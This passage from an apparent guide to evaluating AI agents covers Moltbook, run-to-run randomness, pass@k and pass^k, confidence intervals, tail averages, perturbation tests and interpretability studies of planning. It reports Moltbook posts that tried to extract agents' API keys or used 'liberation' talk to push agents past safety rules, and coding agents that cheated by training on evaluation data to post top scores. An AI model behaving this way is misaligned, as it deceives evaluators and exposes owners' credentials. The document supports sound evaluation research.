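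| No memory, reflection or planning | 21.21 |

Removing memory lowered the rating most, by 4.43 points, and removing planning lowered it least, by 1.24, though the order of removal may have affected these figures. More importantly, every version answered questions about the same two days, which the agents had lived through with the full scaffold. The experiment therefore shows what makes an agent sound believable in an interview, but not whether anyone would have come to the party if the agents had never made daily plans. To test that, Park and colleagues would have had to run the town from the beginning without the planning component, preferably several times, and count how many agents came.

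### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, attracted worldwide attention in January 2026. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) describes simulations like Smallville as Moltbook's closest forerunners. Smallville's researchers knew what they had planted in the simulation, but Moltbook's agents belonged to many people, and readers couldn't see what each owner had told an agent to do.

Some Moltbook posts seemed to show agents becoming conscious, and screenshots of them made international headlines. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) explains that anyone with an API key, a password for software, could post as a registered agent. It also reports that Harlan Stewart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found that several of the most widely shared screenshots either traced back to people's marketing accounts or showed posts that had never appeared on the site. An analysis of Moltbook's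 first three days concluded that it was "fundamentally ambiguous" which posts people had written and which came from AI.

Stewart's findings are good reason to discount those screenshots, but they concern the posts that spread furthest, which aren't a representative sample of the site. People who want attention have more reason to fake a post, so humans could have written a far larger share of the viral posts than of the ordinary ones.

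The site's design could also produce striking patterns without any human author. *The Moltbook Files* cites studies reporting that agents drifted away from the roles their owners had given them and towards the kinds of post that received upvotes. If dramatic posts about freedom or consciousness get upvotes, agents that copy popular posts will write more of them. The result may look like a shared belief or a movement, although each agent is only responding to what it sees on the page.

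The same studies report attempts to get agents to reveal their API keys, and posts that used talk of "liberation" to persuade agents to ignore safety rules. An agent that gives away its owner's key does the same damage whether a person or another agent wrote the message that fooled it.

Claims about what agents do on their own depend heavily on who wrote the posts. Researchers could test such claims on a closed copy of the site, where people can't post, by giving all the agents the same neutral instructions and running the site with and without visible upvotes. If the agents talked about consciousness in both versions, neither the owners nor the voting system would be needed to explain it, though the agents might still be repeating what they had read in training.

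## Lucky runs and lucky starting positions

Most of the Pokémon agents played their games once, and one playthrough isn't enough to tell how often the same agent would do as well again. Chance improves some runs and spoils others, so it doesn't by itself make agents look more competent than they are. But an agent gets credit for luck when somebody chooses which run to show, where the agent starts or which version of a scaffold to keep.

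### How identical runs come apart

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, and each word affects the ones after it. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, describe two runs of one agent that had to add a feature to Django, a toolkit for building websites. Both runs began with the same 93 tokens. In one, the model then wrote "Let me search", searched a single file, and put the new code in the wrong place. In the other, it wrote "Let me check" and searched a whole folder, and its code worked.

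The researchers had set the temperature to zero, which should make the model choose the most likely word every time. But servers introduce tiny rounding differences, for example when they process requests in batches of different sizes, and these can change the model's choice when two words are almost equally likely.

Bjarnason and his colleagues ran three models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, ten times each, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst scores in each set of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero didn't narrow the spread. With one scaffold, it also cut DeepSWE-preview's score from 31.4% to 20.4%.

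Scores on a single task can vary much more, since there are no other tasks to average out the luck. On an expense-claim task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, Qwen scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. Its best score matched Claude Opus's best, so a table of best runs would have shown them tied.

### A favourable start

An agent can also have a lucky starting position. It may start near the exit of a maze, or get a customer who happens to mention the booking number. If the evaluator always loads the same saved state, a hundred repeats will precisely measure how the model's random choices affect its results, but will never include the other starting positions in which it fails.

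The clearest figures on this come from simple questions rather than agent tasks. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote such questions in groups of four. The questions in each group required the same reasoning but differed in details such as names or the layout of a picture. They asked 18 models each question six times. In one group about spatial reasoning, the models failed one version in 78 of 108 attempts and the other three in a combined 11 of 324. A test that included only one of the three easier versions would have made most of the models look dependable at this kind of problem.

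Seeds let evaluators vary the starting position on purpose. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues used ten seeds for each ComtradeBench task, but in their main comparison they ran each seed only once. A low score on one seed could therefore mean a hard start or an unlucky choice by the model. Running each seed several times would help separate these causes.

### At least once, or every time

Evaluators use two measures to describe repeated attempts. If an agent succeeds with probability *p* each time, and the attempts are independent, then

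pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

pass^k = *p*^*k*

The first is the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, as in the earlier calculation for random agents, and the second is the chance that all *k* succeed. An agent that succeeds 20% of the time has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten attempts (1 − 0.8¹⁰), but only about a one in ten million chance of succeeding in all ten. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time succeeds eight times in a row only 43% of the time (0.9⁸).

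pass@k suits work where somebody can check the results cheaply and throw away the failures, as a programmer with good automatic tests can. pass^k suits work where every attempt counts. An airline can't let an agent process the same refund eight times and keep the best result.

When there are several tasks, evaluators calculate each measure for each task and then average the results. Agents with the same ordinary score can differ on these averages. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two agents that both score 60%. One always solves the same 60% of the tasks, while the other has a 60% chance on every task. Over five attempts, the first agent's pass@5 and pass^5 are both 60%, while the second agent's are 99% and 8%. The first agent is much easier to use safely because its owner can learn which tasks not to give it.

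Real agents fall somewhere between these two. DeepSWE-preview, with the scaffold it had trained on, solved 34.4% of tasks on a single try. Its pass@5 was 52.9% and its pass^5 was 15.5%. With the same 34.4% chance on every task, it would have scored about 88% and 0.5%, so it must have found some tasks reliably easy and others nearly impossible. The 37.4-point gap between its two scores is the share of tasks on which five attempts would typically include both successes and failures, so a single run on one of those tasks is weak evidence of how reliably the agent can solve it.

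To estimate the measures from *n* runs with *c* successes, evaluators count the possible sets of *k* runs:

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. Suppose an agent succeeds in eight of ten runs. There are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to choose five of the runs, and C(8, 5) = 56 of these contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^5 is 56/252, or about 22%. Raising 0.8 to the fifth power gives 33%, but that method overestimates pass^5 on average.

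### Choosing the run and tuning the scaffold

In the experiments by Bjarnason and his colleagues, the standard deviation of scores between runs was typically 1.5 points. A developer who makes ten such runs and publishes only the best will report a score about 2.3 points above the agent's true average.

The best of many runs can also be one in which the agent cheated. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts which flights will leave late. They scored each finished program by its AUC, the chance that it rates a late flight as more likely to be late than a punctual one. In their main experiment, they ran each of six combinations of agent and model 52 times. Ten of the 312 runs broke the rules on data, for instance by training on flights reserved for evaluation, and these included the seven highest-scoring runs.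 The highest score was 0.8293, compared with 0.7695 for the best run that followed the rules.

Making several attempts and keeping the best is fine if the aim is a good program and someone checks the program before it is kept. Taking the best of three attempts, after rejecting any that broke the rules, raised the typical result from 0.7412 to 0.7493. But the developer should report such a result as the product of the whole procedure of three attempts, a check and a choice.

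Tuning a scaffold is like choosing among runs, except that the developer chooses among versions of the scaffold. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions on the same 50 tasks, and each version has a 50% chance of solving each task. The best of the 20 will score about 63% by luck alone. The developer will probably have a plausible explanation for why that version works, but its score will fall back to about 50% on fresh tasks.

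But fresh tasks from the same source may not be enough. The flight agents could check their work on labelled flights from 2006, and the researchers scored the finished programs on a million other flights from that year. The programs ranked almost identically on both sets, so the agents had not simply memorised the flights they could see. Yet on flights from 2007, the programs kept only a third of their improvement over the original code. These agents were tuning a prediction program rather than a scaffold, but a scaffold tuned on one set of websites or games could lose much of its advantage elsewhere for the same reason.

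### How much a few runs can establish

Suppose an agent succeeds in 12 of 15 runs. The observed rate is 80%, but an agent with a rather different true rate could easily have produced the same result. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible rates:

[ *r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *r* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of runs, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 12 successes in 15 runs, the interval is about 55% to 93%, so the agent might fail nearly half the time or only rarely.

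The simpler formula in many textbooks, *r* ± *z*√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*), gives 60% to just over 100%. After 15 successes in 15 runs, it gives exactly 100% with no uncertainty, whereas the Wilson interval runs from 80% to 100%. Neither formula corrects for a favourable start. If all 15 runs began from the same position, the interval describes the agent's success rate only from that position.

Comparing two agents takes more runs, because both results are uncertain. A common rule for the number of runs each agent needs is

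*n* ≈ 16 × (standard deviation / difference)²

With the typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, an 80% chance of detecting a real 2-point difference between two agents on SWE-bench Verified requires 9 runs of each agent. A 1-point difference requires 36 runs of each. Every run covers all 500 tasks.

Scores on a single task are noisier. Among the flight runs that followed the rules, a typical combination's scores had a standard deviation of 0.0107, which is larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst combinations' averages. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared three-run averages for combinations that used the same model, the weaker combination came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Detecting the largest differences they saw between agents on the same model would take 39 to 113 runs of each agent, depending on the model.

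The advantage of a larger model was easier to establish. The same agents did better with it by more than seven standard errors across all the runs, but somebody who ran each model once would have preferred the smaller one 28% of the time.

### Repeating a task and adding new ones

Repeating a task shows how steadily an agent performs that task. It doesn't show how the agent would do on others. If an evaluator runs *t* tasks *r* times each, the variance of the average score is roughly

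*B*/*t* + *W*/(*tr*)

*B* is the variation in the agent's true success rate from task to task, and *W* is the average variation between runs of the same task. More repeats shrink only the second term. An agent that always solves the same 25 of 50 tasks will score 50% however often the evaluator repeats the test, so the score looks perfectly precise. But on another 50 tasks from the same pool, its score would typically differ from 50% by about 7 points.

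Adding new tasks shrinks both terms, but it can't remove the scaffold effects that Hardy and colleagues found in model rankings. Across the nine benchmarks they studied, adding unlimited similar tasks would raise the reliability of those rankings by at most 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliability could exceed 0.75 this way only on CORE-Bench Hard and SciCode.

Using more scaffolds would improve reliability, but it might take a great many. For Online-Mind2Web, the least reliable of the nine benchmarks, the researchers' formula implies that reaching a reliability of 0.75 would take roughly 17 times as many scaffolds, even with unlimited tasks. That estimate extrapolates far from only two scaffolds, so it indicates the scale of the problem rather than a target.

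A general ranking of models costs less when its tasks are spread over different benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues project that using nine benchmarks instead of one, with the same total number of tasks, would raise reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. About 14 tasks from each benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 for $8,144, while the full set cost more than $47,000. These projections assume that the ranking should cover many kinds of work, so a cheaper ranking that includes airline bookings would be of little use to a company that wants an agent to repair software.

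Their analysis can't show how many times to repeat each task, because the leaderboard rarely has more than one run of the same model, scaffold and task. That number has to come from studies of repeated runs, and it depends on how small a difference the evaluation needs to detect.

### Better scores, uneven consistency

Rabanser and colleagues tested whether agents have become more consistent as they have improved. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task in GAIA and in the corrected airline subset of τ-bench. For each task they calculated

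consistency = (2*r* − 1)²

where *r* is the share of the five runs that succeeded. The result is 1 if all the runs succeed or all fail, and it approaches 0 as the results approach an even split. Consistency stayed low even for recent models, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a problem, which gives their runs more ways to differ.

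Rabanser and colleagues argue that consistency needs a separate measure because current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. They accept that a model that never failed would not need one, since it would always be consistent. Their two agents both score 60% but differ in consistency, which the ordinary score does not measure.

Consistency isn't evidence of planning, though. An agent that sends an empty reply every time gets a perfect score under the formula, and so does a fixed script in an environment that never changes. The study also found that agents tended to use the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. It treats this as a weakness in planning, which it might be, but a planner that sees two equally good routes has no reason to take the same one every time.

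*Humanity's First Exam* measures consistency on problems that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the 544 questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would get all four versions of a question right four times each, which takes 16 correct answers. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure.

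A model with an independent 97% chance of getting each question right would get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time. The models did better than that because their failures clustered on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time, and the rest from questions it got right only on some tries. Repeating a question reveals inconsistency only in the second case.

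The researchers kept only questions that at least one model in a test panel had got wrong, so the 86% doesn't estimate how models handle everyday questions. It also doesn't show that people are more consistent, because nobody asked them the same question repeatedly. People working without calculators or other aids got 91% of the original questions right on a single try, which is below the best models' scores. The models also had no tools and only one turn. An agent may make hundreds of such small judgements in one task, and the effect of an occasional slip depends on whether the agent can notice it and recover.

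### Worst cases and tail averages

An average can hide rare disasters. Suppose three agents each make ten runs, scored from 0 to 1.

| Agent | Scores in ten runs | Average | Worst run | Average of the worst two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 every time | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.9 eight times, 0.8 once, 0 once | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |
| C | 1.0 eight times, 0 twice | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

The average doesn't distinguish these agents, and the worst run doesn't distinguish B from C. The last column is a *tail average*, here the average of the worst fifth of runs. Financial analysts call it conditional value at risk, or CVaR, and use it to judge how severe losses are on bad days.

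The worst run also depends on how many runs the evaluator makes. A disaster that happens once in 50 runs has an 18% chance of appearing in ten runs and an 87% chance in a hundred. An agent that is tested more will therefore tend to have a worse worst run, so comparisons need equal numbers of runs. A tail average over a fixed share of the runs is less sensitive to the number of runs, though with ten runs it still includes only two results.

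On ComtradeBench, GPT-5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 had nearly the same average score over 50 runs, 0.930 and 0.924. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues report that GPT-5's worst run scored 0, while Haiku's scored 0.787. The worst fifth of runs averaged 0.720 for GPT-5 and 0.799 for Haiku. But GPT-5 scored at least 0.9 in 72% of its runs, compared with 60% for Haiku. A user who can discard bad results might reasonably prefer GPT-5, and one who can't might prefer Haiku.

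Even a tail average may understate harm. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still get an excellent average. They treat any decline in safety as a separate failure.

### When one success is enough

For dangerous abilities, a single success is often enough to show that an agent can do something, so counting its failures misses the point. If an agent has broken into a properly secured test server, its developer can no longer say that it can't, however many other attempts failed.

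Inferring skill from a success requires that the success be real, confirmed by the state of the server rather than by the agent's report, and achieved without a leaked password or a hint from a person. Chance must also be an unlikely explanation, given every attempt that anyone made. Suppose an agent succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. If a random agent would succeed once in 10,000 attempts, it would have about a 10% chance of at least one success in 1,000, so the result is weak evidence of skill. If a random agent would succeed only once in ten million attempts, the result is very unlikely to be luck of that kind. An evaluator who doesn't know about the 999 failures can't do this calculation.

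Even a sound inference shows only that this agent can sometimes do this task from this kind of starting position. It doesn't show that the agent planned its actions, or that the model could do the same with another scaffold.

How much a low success rate matters depends on what happens after the attacker fails. With a 1% chance per attempt, someone who can try 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the first failure alerts the defenders, the attacker has only a 1% chance. An attack that needs eight separate steps to work in a row is harder still, and pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed, is a better guide to it.

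Failures are weaker evidence than successes. After 20 failed attempts and no successes, the Wilson interval for the true success rate still extends up to 16%. At that rate, an attacker with ten tries would have a more than 80% chance of succeeding at least once.

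## Changing the environment to test for a plan

Repeated runs measure how reliable an agent is, but an agent can be perfectly reliable without planning ahead. A more direct test for planning is a *perturbation*, a deliberate change to something a planner would take into account. If the agent is planning, its behaviour should change as the new situation requires.

Orkin describes a test of this kind on a soldier in *F.E.A.R.* The soldier normally walks through a door, sees the player and starts firing. In the test, the player holds the door shut with his body. The soldier tries to open it and fails, so he kicks it. When that fails too, he dives through a window and ends up close enough to hit the player. After each failure, the program records the obstacle and the planner searches for another way to reach the same goal.

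A hand-written rule such as "open, then kick, then try the window" would produce the same behaviour at this one door. We know the soldier replanned because Orkin explains the code. Someone without the code could vary the room, such as by removing the window and adding a second door, and see whether the soldier kept finding a way in.

The matching test for squads is a thought experiment. Suppose the player stands still in a spot where soldiers usually arrive from both sides. We move most of the cover straight in front of him and leave one covered position at his side, a longer walk away. A squad with a joint plan to surround him would still send somebody to the side. *F.E.A.R.*'s squad code only sends soldiers to valid cover nearer the player, so they would most likely all come from the front. Each soldier would then pass the door test without the squad showing a joint plan.

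### A grid with a key, a door and a detour

A small grid makes it possible to work out in advance what a fixed script, a reactive policy and a planner would each do.

```
. # # # #
. # # # #
K # # # #
A D . # #
. # . # #
. # . . G
. # # # .
. . . . .
```

The agent starts at A and has to reach G. It sees the whole map, moves one square at a time and can't enter a wall (#). The door, D, opens only if the agent has picked up the key, K, by stepping on it. Fetching the key and going through the door takes 8 moves. The detour along the bottom takes 10 and needs no key.

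The fixed script is up, down, right, right, down, down, right, right. The reactive policy steps towards the key until it picks it up, then steps right if it can and down if it can't. The planner compares the possible routes and takes the shortest. On this map, all three make the same 8 moves.

| Change | Fixed script | Reactive policy | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key moves to the top left corner | Misses the key and fails | Fetches the key and arrives in 12 moves | Leaves the key and takes the detour, in 10 moves |
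| A wall fills the square beyond the door | Gets stuck in the doorway | Gets stuck in the doorway | Takes the detour at once, in 10 moves |
| The two walls at the end of the door's row disappear, leaving a dead end just above G | Arrives in 8 moves as before | Walks into the dead end and stays there | Arrives in 8 moves as before |
| The map calls the key a "vell" and the door a "tarn" | Arrives in 8 moves as before | Sees no key and doesn't move | Arrives in 8 moves if the rules explain the names, and otherwise can take the detour |

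None of these changes separates all three agents by success alone. The dead end makes the reactive policy fail, but not the script. Moving the key makes the script fail, but the reactive policy still reaches the goal, so an evaluator has to compare its 12 moves with the planner's 10. The size of the change also matters. If the key moved up by only one square, both routes would take 10 moves, and a planner could choose either.

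### Puzzles with new names

Renaming became a popular test of whether language models can plan. PlanBench, which Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues introduced in 2022, includes a block-stacking puzzle called Blocksworld and a disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, that keeps the rules but changes the names. A planner that works from the rules should do equally well on both. Some early language models solved none of the disguised problems, which suggested that they depended on familiar words.

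Those results are now out of date. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini-3-flash, working unaided, averaged 97% on four sets of PlanBench problems, including Mystery Blocksworld. Not every recent model does as well. GPT-5-mini averaged 77%, and GPT-5.4 scored 100% on three of the four sets with a scaffold built for planning but did much worse without it.

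PlanBench's Blocksworld problems are also small, with at most five blocks and shortest solutions of at most 16 steps. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 new, much harder problems of eight kinds, some with hundreds of blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. Each model had to write out a complete plan without tools, and a program checked it. The researchers then replaced every name in the problems, including actions like "drive", with a random string.

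| Solver | Solved with normal names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a planning program | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer problems when they were disguised, and recognising them doesn't seem to explain its success. Its reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight kinds of problem from their structure and never recognised the other four, yet its total fell by 7 in each group, from 104 to 97 and from 141 to 134.

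Some of these problems also require less looking ahead than the length of their solutions suggests. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from scratch, a method that works for any number of blocks. It did less well on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle in which one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. It solved 15 of the 45 problems with normal names, compared with 22 for Scorpion Maidu.

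*Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (Rada and Lisý, 2026) disguises noughts and crosses more thoroughly. In one version, players take turns claiming numbers from 6 to 14, and the first to hold three that add up to 30 wins. This is the same game, because the numbers fit into a three-by-three square whose rows, columns and diagonals all add up to 30. Of six small and medium-sized models, three chose the best moves more often in this version than in the ordinary one, one did so equally often, and two did so less often, by about 10 and 12 percentage points.

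Models often named the original game in their reasoning, so Rada and Lisý conclude that a disguise doesn't cleanly separate recall from reasoning. But Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite named the game in only a quarter of its reasoning summaries for the number version and still chose a best move 99% of the time.

However, a model can cope with a disguise without looking far ahead. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 each played ten games of ordinary Connect Four against a search program that sometimes makes mistakes. The models lost all 30 games and made an average of 10.3 moves per game.

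### Altered websites, software and games

A change can also affect how an action works. *StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built ten websites with 149 tasks and altered them in six ways. In one version, some buttons and links needed a double click, and a single click only selected them. GPT-5.2 passed 55.5% of the checkpoints on the normal sites and 23.4% on this version. The older o4-mini fell from 61.4% to 33.7%. Computer science graduate students passed every checkpoint on both and needed less than one extra step on average.

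Even when the page explained the new rule, GPT-5.2 passed only 29.0% of the checkpoints, so most of the drop must have a cause other than failure to work out the rule. The 100-step limit may be part of it, since GPT-5.2 used an average of 96 steps without the explanation and 93 with it. An evaluator who tested only the unexplained version could easily have blamed the drop on the agents' inability to work out the rule.

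In software tasks, changing the code can remove details that a model remembers from training. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) disguised the public code behind SWE-bench Verified. They renamed files and functions, so that QuerySet might become LedgerSuite, changed the order of definitions, and rewrote code near the bug. They checked that the altered program behaved as before and still contained the bug. The pass rates of four models fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. Renaming caused most of the drop, while rewording the task description made little difference.

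To test whether unfamiliar names simply make code harder to understand, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini 110 tasks that developers had created after the model's release, which it was unlikely to have seen. It solved 17.27% both with and without the disguise. On SWE-bench Verified, the same disguise had cut its score from 46.8% to 35.6%.

The comparison is useful but not conclusive. GPT-5.4-mini lost about a quarter of its successes on the older tasks. The same proportional loss on the newer tasks would be only four or five successes, so random variation could hide it.

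The experiment is also better evidence about memory than about planning. On one Django problem, an agent took 37 actions in the familiar code and 217 in the disguised code, but submitted the same fix. The agent could still work out where to look in the disguised code, even though it no longer knew in advance.

A test can avoid adding difficulty by making the task easier. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, with neural networks that had learned to play Atari games by trial and error. In *Pong*, the computer opponent moves its paddle up and down with the ball, and networks had learned to use that paddle as a guide to the ball's height. The researchers made the opponent stand still after each return, which should help a player who watches the ball but removes the networks' guide.

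Across 15 games with one change each, people improved on 13, while IMPALA, the most robust of the standard networks, lost more than half its score on 10. Each network had trained on a single game, so these figures don't predict how a language model would do. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) tested language-model agents on unfamiliar games and found a milder effect. Changing the layout or characters could slow their learning even though the rules stayed the same.

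### Editing what the agent writes

An evaluator can change the agent's written reasoning instead of the environment. Rewriting the soldiers' dialogue in *F.E.A.R.* would not have changed what they did, but a language model reads its own reasoning before it acts, so changing that text may well change what it does.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, tested this on a nine-by-nine grid with a key and a locked door. The agent used gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, which reasoned in writing before each move. The researchers combined the map from one decision with the opening part of the reasoning from another, which had led to a different move, and made the model choose immediately. On average, the model assigned a probability of 60% to 67% to the move that reasoning had led to, and 13% to 17% to the move it had originally made on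 the map it was shown.

They also inserted a single sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct. When the model had given a probability below 70% to the move it eventually made, the sentence changed its first choice every time. When that probability was 95% or more, the sentence still changed the first choice in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed it in 9.6% of all cases.

The reasoning therefore strongly affects the action, but this isn't evidence of a good plan. A model that follows whatever it has just read would behave the same way, whereas a planner that has the map should reject some bad suggestions. The researchers cut the reasoning short, so we don't know how often the model would have corrected itself had it continued. A more informative test would change one fact in the reasoning, such as the position of the key, and check whether the later steps changed to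 fit.

Even when the reasoning affects the action, some of it may have no effect. Okcu and colleagues found that the model's preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning text. They also give three examples in which the model had chosen to walk into a wall, even though it correctly answered, when asked, that the direction was blocked.

*ReflAct* (2025) describes a similar effect in ALFWorld, the simulated household. When the agent had to heat an apple, replacing or removing its written thought changed the probabilities of its next action. Written thoughts also made the agent more decisive, which helps only if the thoughts are right. Over 134 tasks with a small Llama model, the average entropy of the agent's choice, a measure of uncertainty, was 1.23 without written thoughts and 0.30 with them.

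### Looking for a plan inside the network

A model can write down its plan, as GPT-5.5 did when it built a simulator for one of the ARC-AGI-3 games. It might also plan without writing anything, and researchers have looked for signs of this in the activity inside neural networks.

In 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude 3.5 Haiku picks possible rhymes before it starts a line, then writes the line to end with one of them. The best-known example is a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) recounts that patterns of activity for "rabbit" and "habit" appeared at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the pattern for "rabbit", the model changed its wording to lead up to "habit". They also inserted the patterns for "rabbit" and "green" into 25 other poems, and the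 line ended with the inserted word 70% of the time.

This test changed the plan itself, and the earlier words changed to suit the new ending. But the plan covers only one line of verse, and the test has no obstacles and no environment that can respond.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, explain why finding a future word inside a model isn't enough to show that the model is planning. A model that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 may contain information about the next few numbers without planning anything. They count an internal pattern as planning only if it causes the later word and also shapes the words that lead up to it. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is", for example, a model must have "accountant" ready before it can choose "an" over "a". They tested five Qwen-3 models, and only the largest, with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a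 network), did this consistently. On couplets, even the larger models seldom planned far ahead.

Other studies of rhyme also suggest that planning depends on model size. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found clear signs of advance preparation at the line break only in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models it tested. Gemma-2-2B showed no planning on the "grab it" poem. In *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), small open models seemed to choose the rhyme only when they reached it, though the tools may have missed a plan stored in some other form. *What's the Plan?* reports that a simpler method can steer rhymes in many models. By Hanna and Ameisen's definition, though, steering the last word would show planning only if the words before it changed too.

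A network that plays Sokoban provides fuller evidence of planning. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error, with no built-in simulator or search routine. They counted the network as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

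They first trained simple classifiers to predict, from the network's activity for each square, whether and from which direction the player would next step onto it, and whether and in which direction a box would next leave it. Together, these predictions often formed complete routes from boxes to targets. In some levels, the network seemed to start with an obvious route, then replace it because it wouldn't work. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps at the start, the internal plan became more accurate.

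The researchers then altered the plan in 200 levels where the player could take a short route or a long one and normally took the short one. They added the pattern for "never step here" to squares on the short route, and a pattern for the right direction at the start of the long one. The player took the long route and solved the level in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer of the network they changed. A similar change to the route of a box worked in 56% to 81% of cases. Random patterns of similar strength worked in 28% to 34% of cases for the player and 4% to 32% for boxes.

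This is strong evidence that the network acts on an internal plan. The evidence that it evaluates plans is weaker, because it rests mainly on selected examples. The network was also trained on only one kind of puzzle, for 250 million steps, and its design differs from a language model's.

Editing the internal activity worked much less well on gpt-oss-20b. Okcu and colleagues could tell from the activity how settled the model was on a move, but pushing the activity towards a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than pushing it in a random direction. The information they read from the activity may have played no part in the decision, or they may have edited the wrong place.

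### Planners that fail and habits that pass

People also do badly on some altered tasks. In the Atari study, they scored lower when Delfosse and colleagues changed the maze in *Ms. Pac-Man*, perhaps because they were tired or had learned a safe path through the old one. The chess masters in Simon's account lost most of their advantage when the pieces were placed at random, even though chess masters can plan. Planners also rely on familiar patterns because it saves them work. A drop in score is therefore weak evidence against planning. It is more informative to see what the agent does after its first failure, such as whether it looks for another route after hitting a wall or keeps walking into it.

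A success can also mislead, because a learned habit may work in many situations that are new to the agent. The Blocksworld recipe still works when the names and number of blocks change. On the small grid, an agent with a table of the right moves for each altered map would pass every test without looking ahead.

Evaluators can make such habits less useful by pairing changes that look alike but call for different responses. When the key moves to the top left corner, the planner should leave it there. If a wall also blocks the detour, the planner should fetch the key. An agent that always fetches distant keys, or always ignores them, fails one of these two tests.

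Each of the grid's 21 walls could be present or absent, which gives about two million possible maps. If an agent takes the shortest route on a large random sample of maps it has never seen, it is very unlikely to be recalling stored answers. It might still be using a good rule of thumb instead of a full search. The best way to find such a rule would be to examine the maps on which the agent took a longer route.

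## How to run an evaluation that controls for these errors

Trivial agents, repeated runs and altered environments each reveal a different error, so most evaluations need several of them. The procedure in this section has nine steps, all illustrated with the same hypothetical evaluation, whose figures are invented.

A garage wants an agent to schedule repairs. For each job, the agent has to order the right parts and book the repair for the first day when all the parts will be in and a bay is free. The test has 500 tasks, made from 100 jobs in five versions each.

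| What the team ran (invented) | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Full system | 72% |
| Fixed script in the same scaffold | 41% |
| Model with minimal help | 38% |
| Full system after perturbation | 50% |

### 1. Write down the claim and the decisions it concerns

A team that chooses its claim after seeing the score will be tempted to pick one that fits the result. The garage's team writes, "The model plans repairs, and replans when a delivery is late." That claim covers which supplier to use, what to do after a failed order, which day to book and how to handle a delay.

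The claim also determines how much evidence the team needs. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, point out that a few confirmed cases are enough to show that an agent sometimes deletes databases. A claim about what makes agents succeed needs much more careful measurement.

Registering a prediction in advance takes an hour or two and means giving up the freedom to change the claim later. It doesn't protect against a bad scorer. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues predicted in their registration that faults which grew worse during a run would hurt agents more than steady faults with the same average. GPT-5's results confirmed this by 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1 with the scorer they had named, but the difference disappeared when they graded the same runs against the true records.

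### 2. List who makes each decision

The team reads the scaffold's code and fills in a table.

| Decision | Full scaffold | Minimal scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Which supplier to use | Code picks the cheapest with stock | Model |
| What to do after a failed order | Code retries, then tries the next supplier | Model |
| Which day to book | Model | Model |
| Noticing that a delivery has slipped | Code sends an alert | Model |
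| What to do about the delay | Model | Model |

With the full scaffold, the model makes only two of the five decisions, so the 72% can't show that it recovers from failed orders or notices delays.

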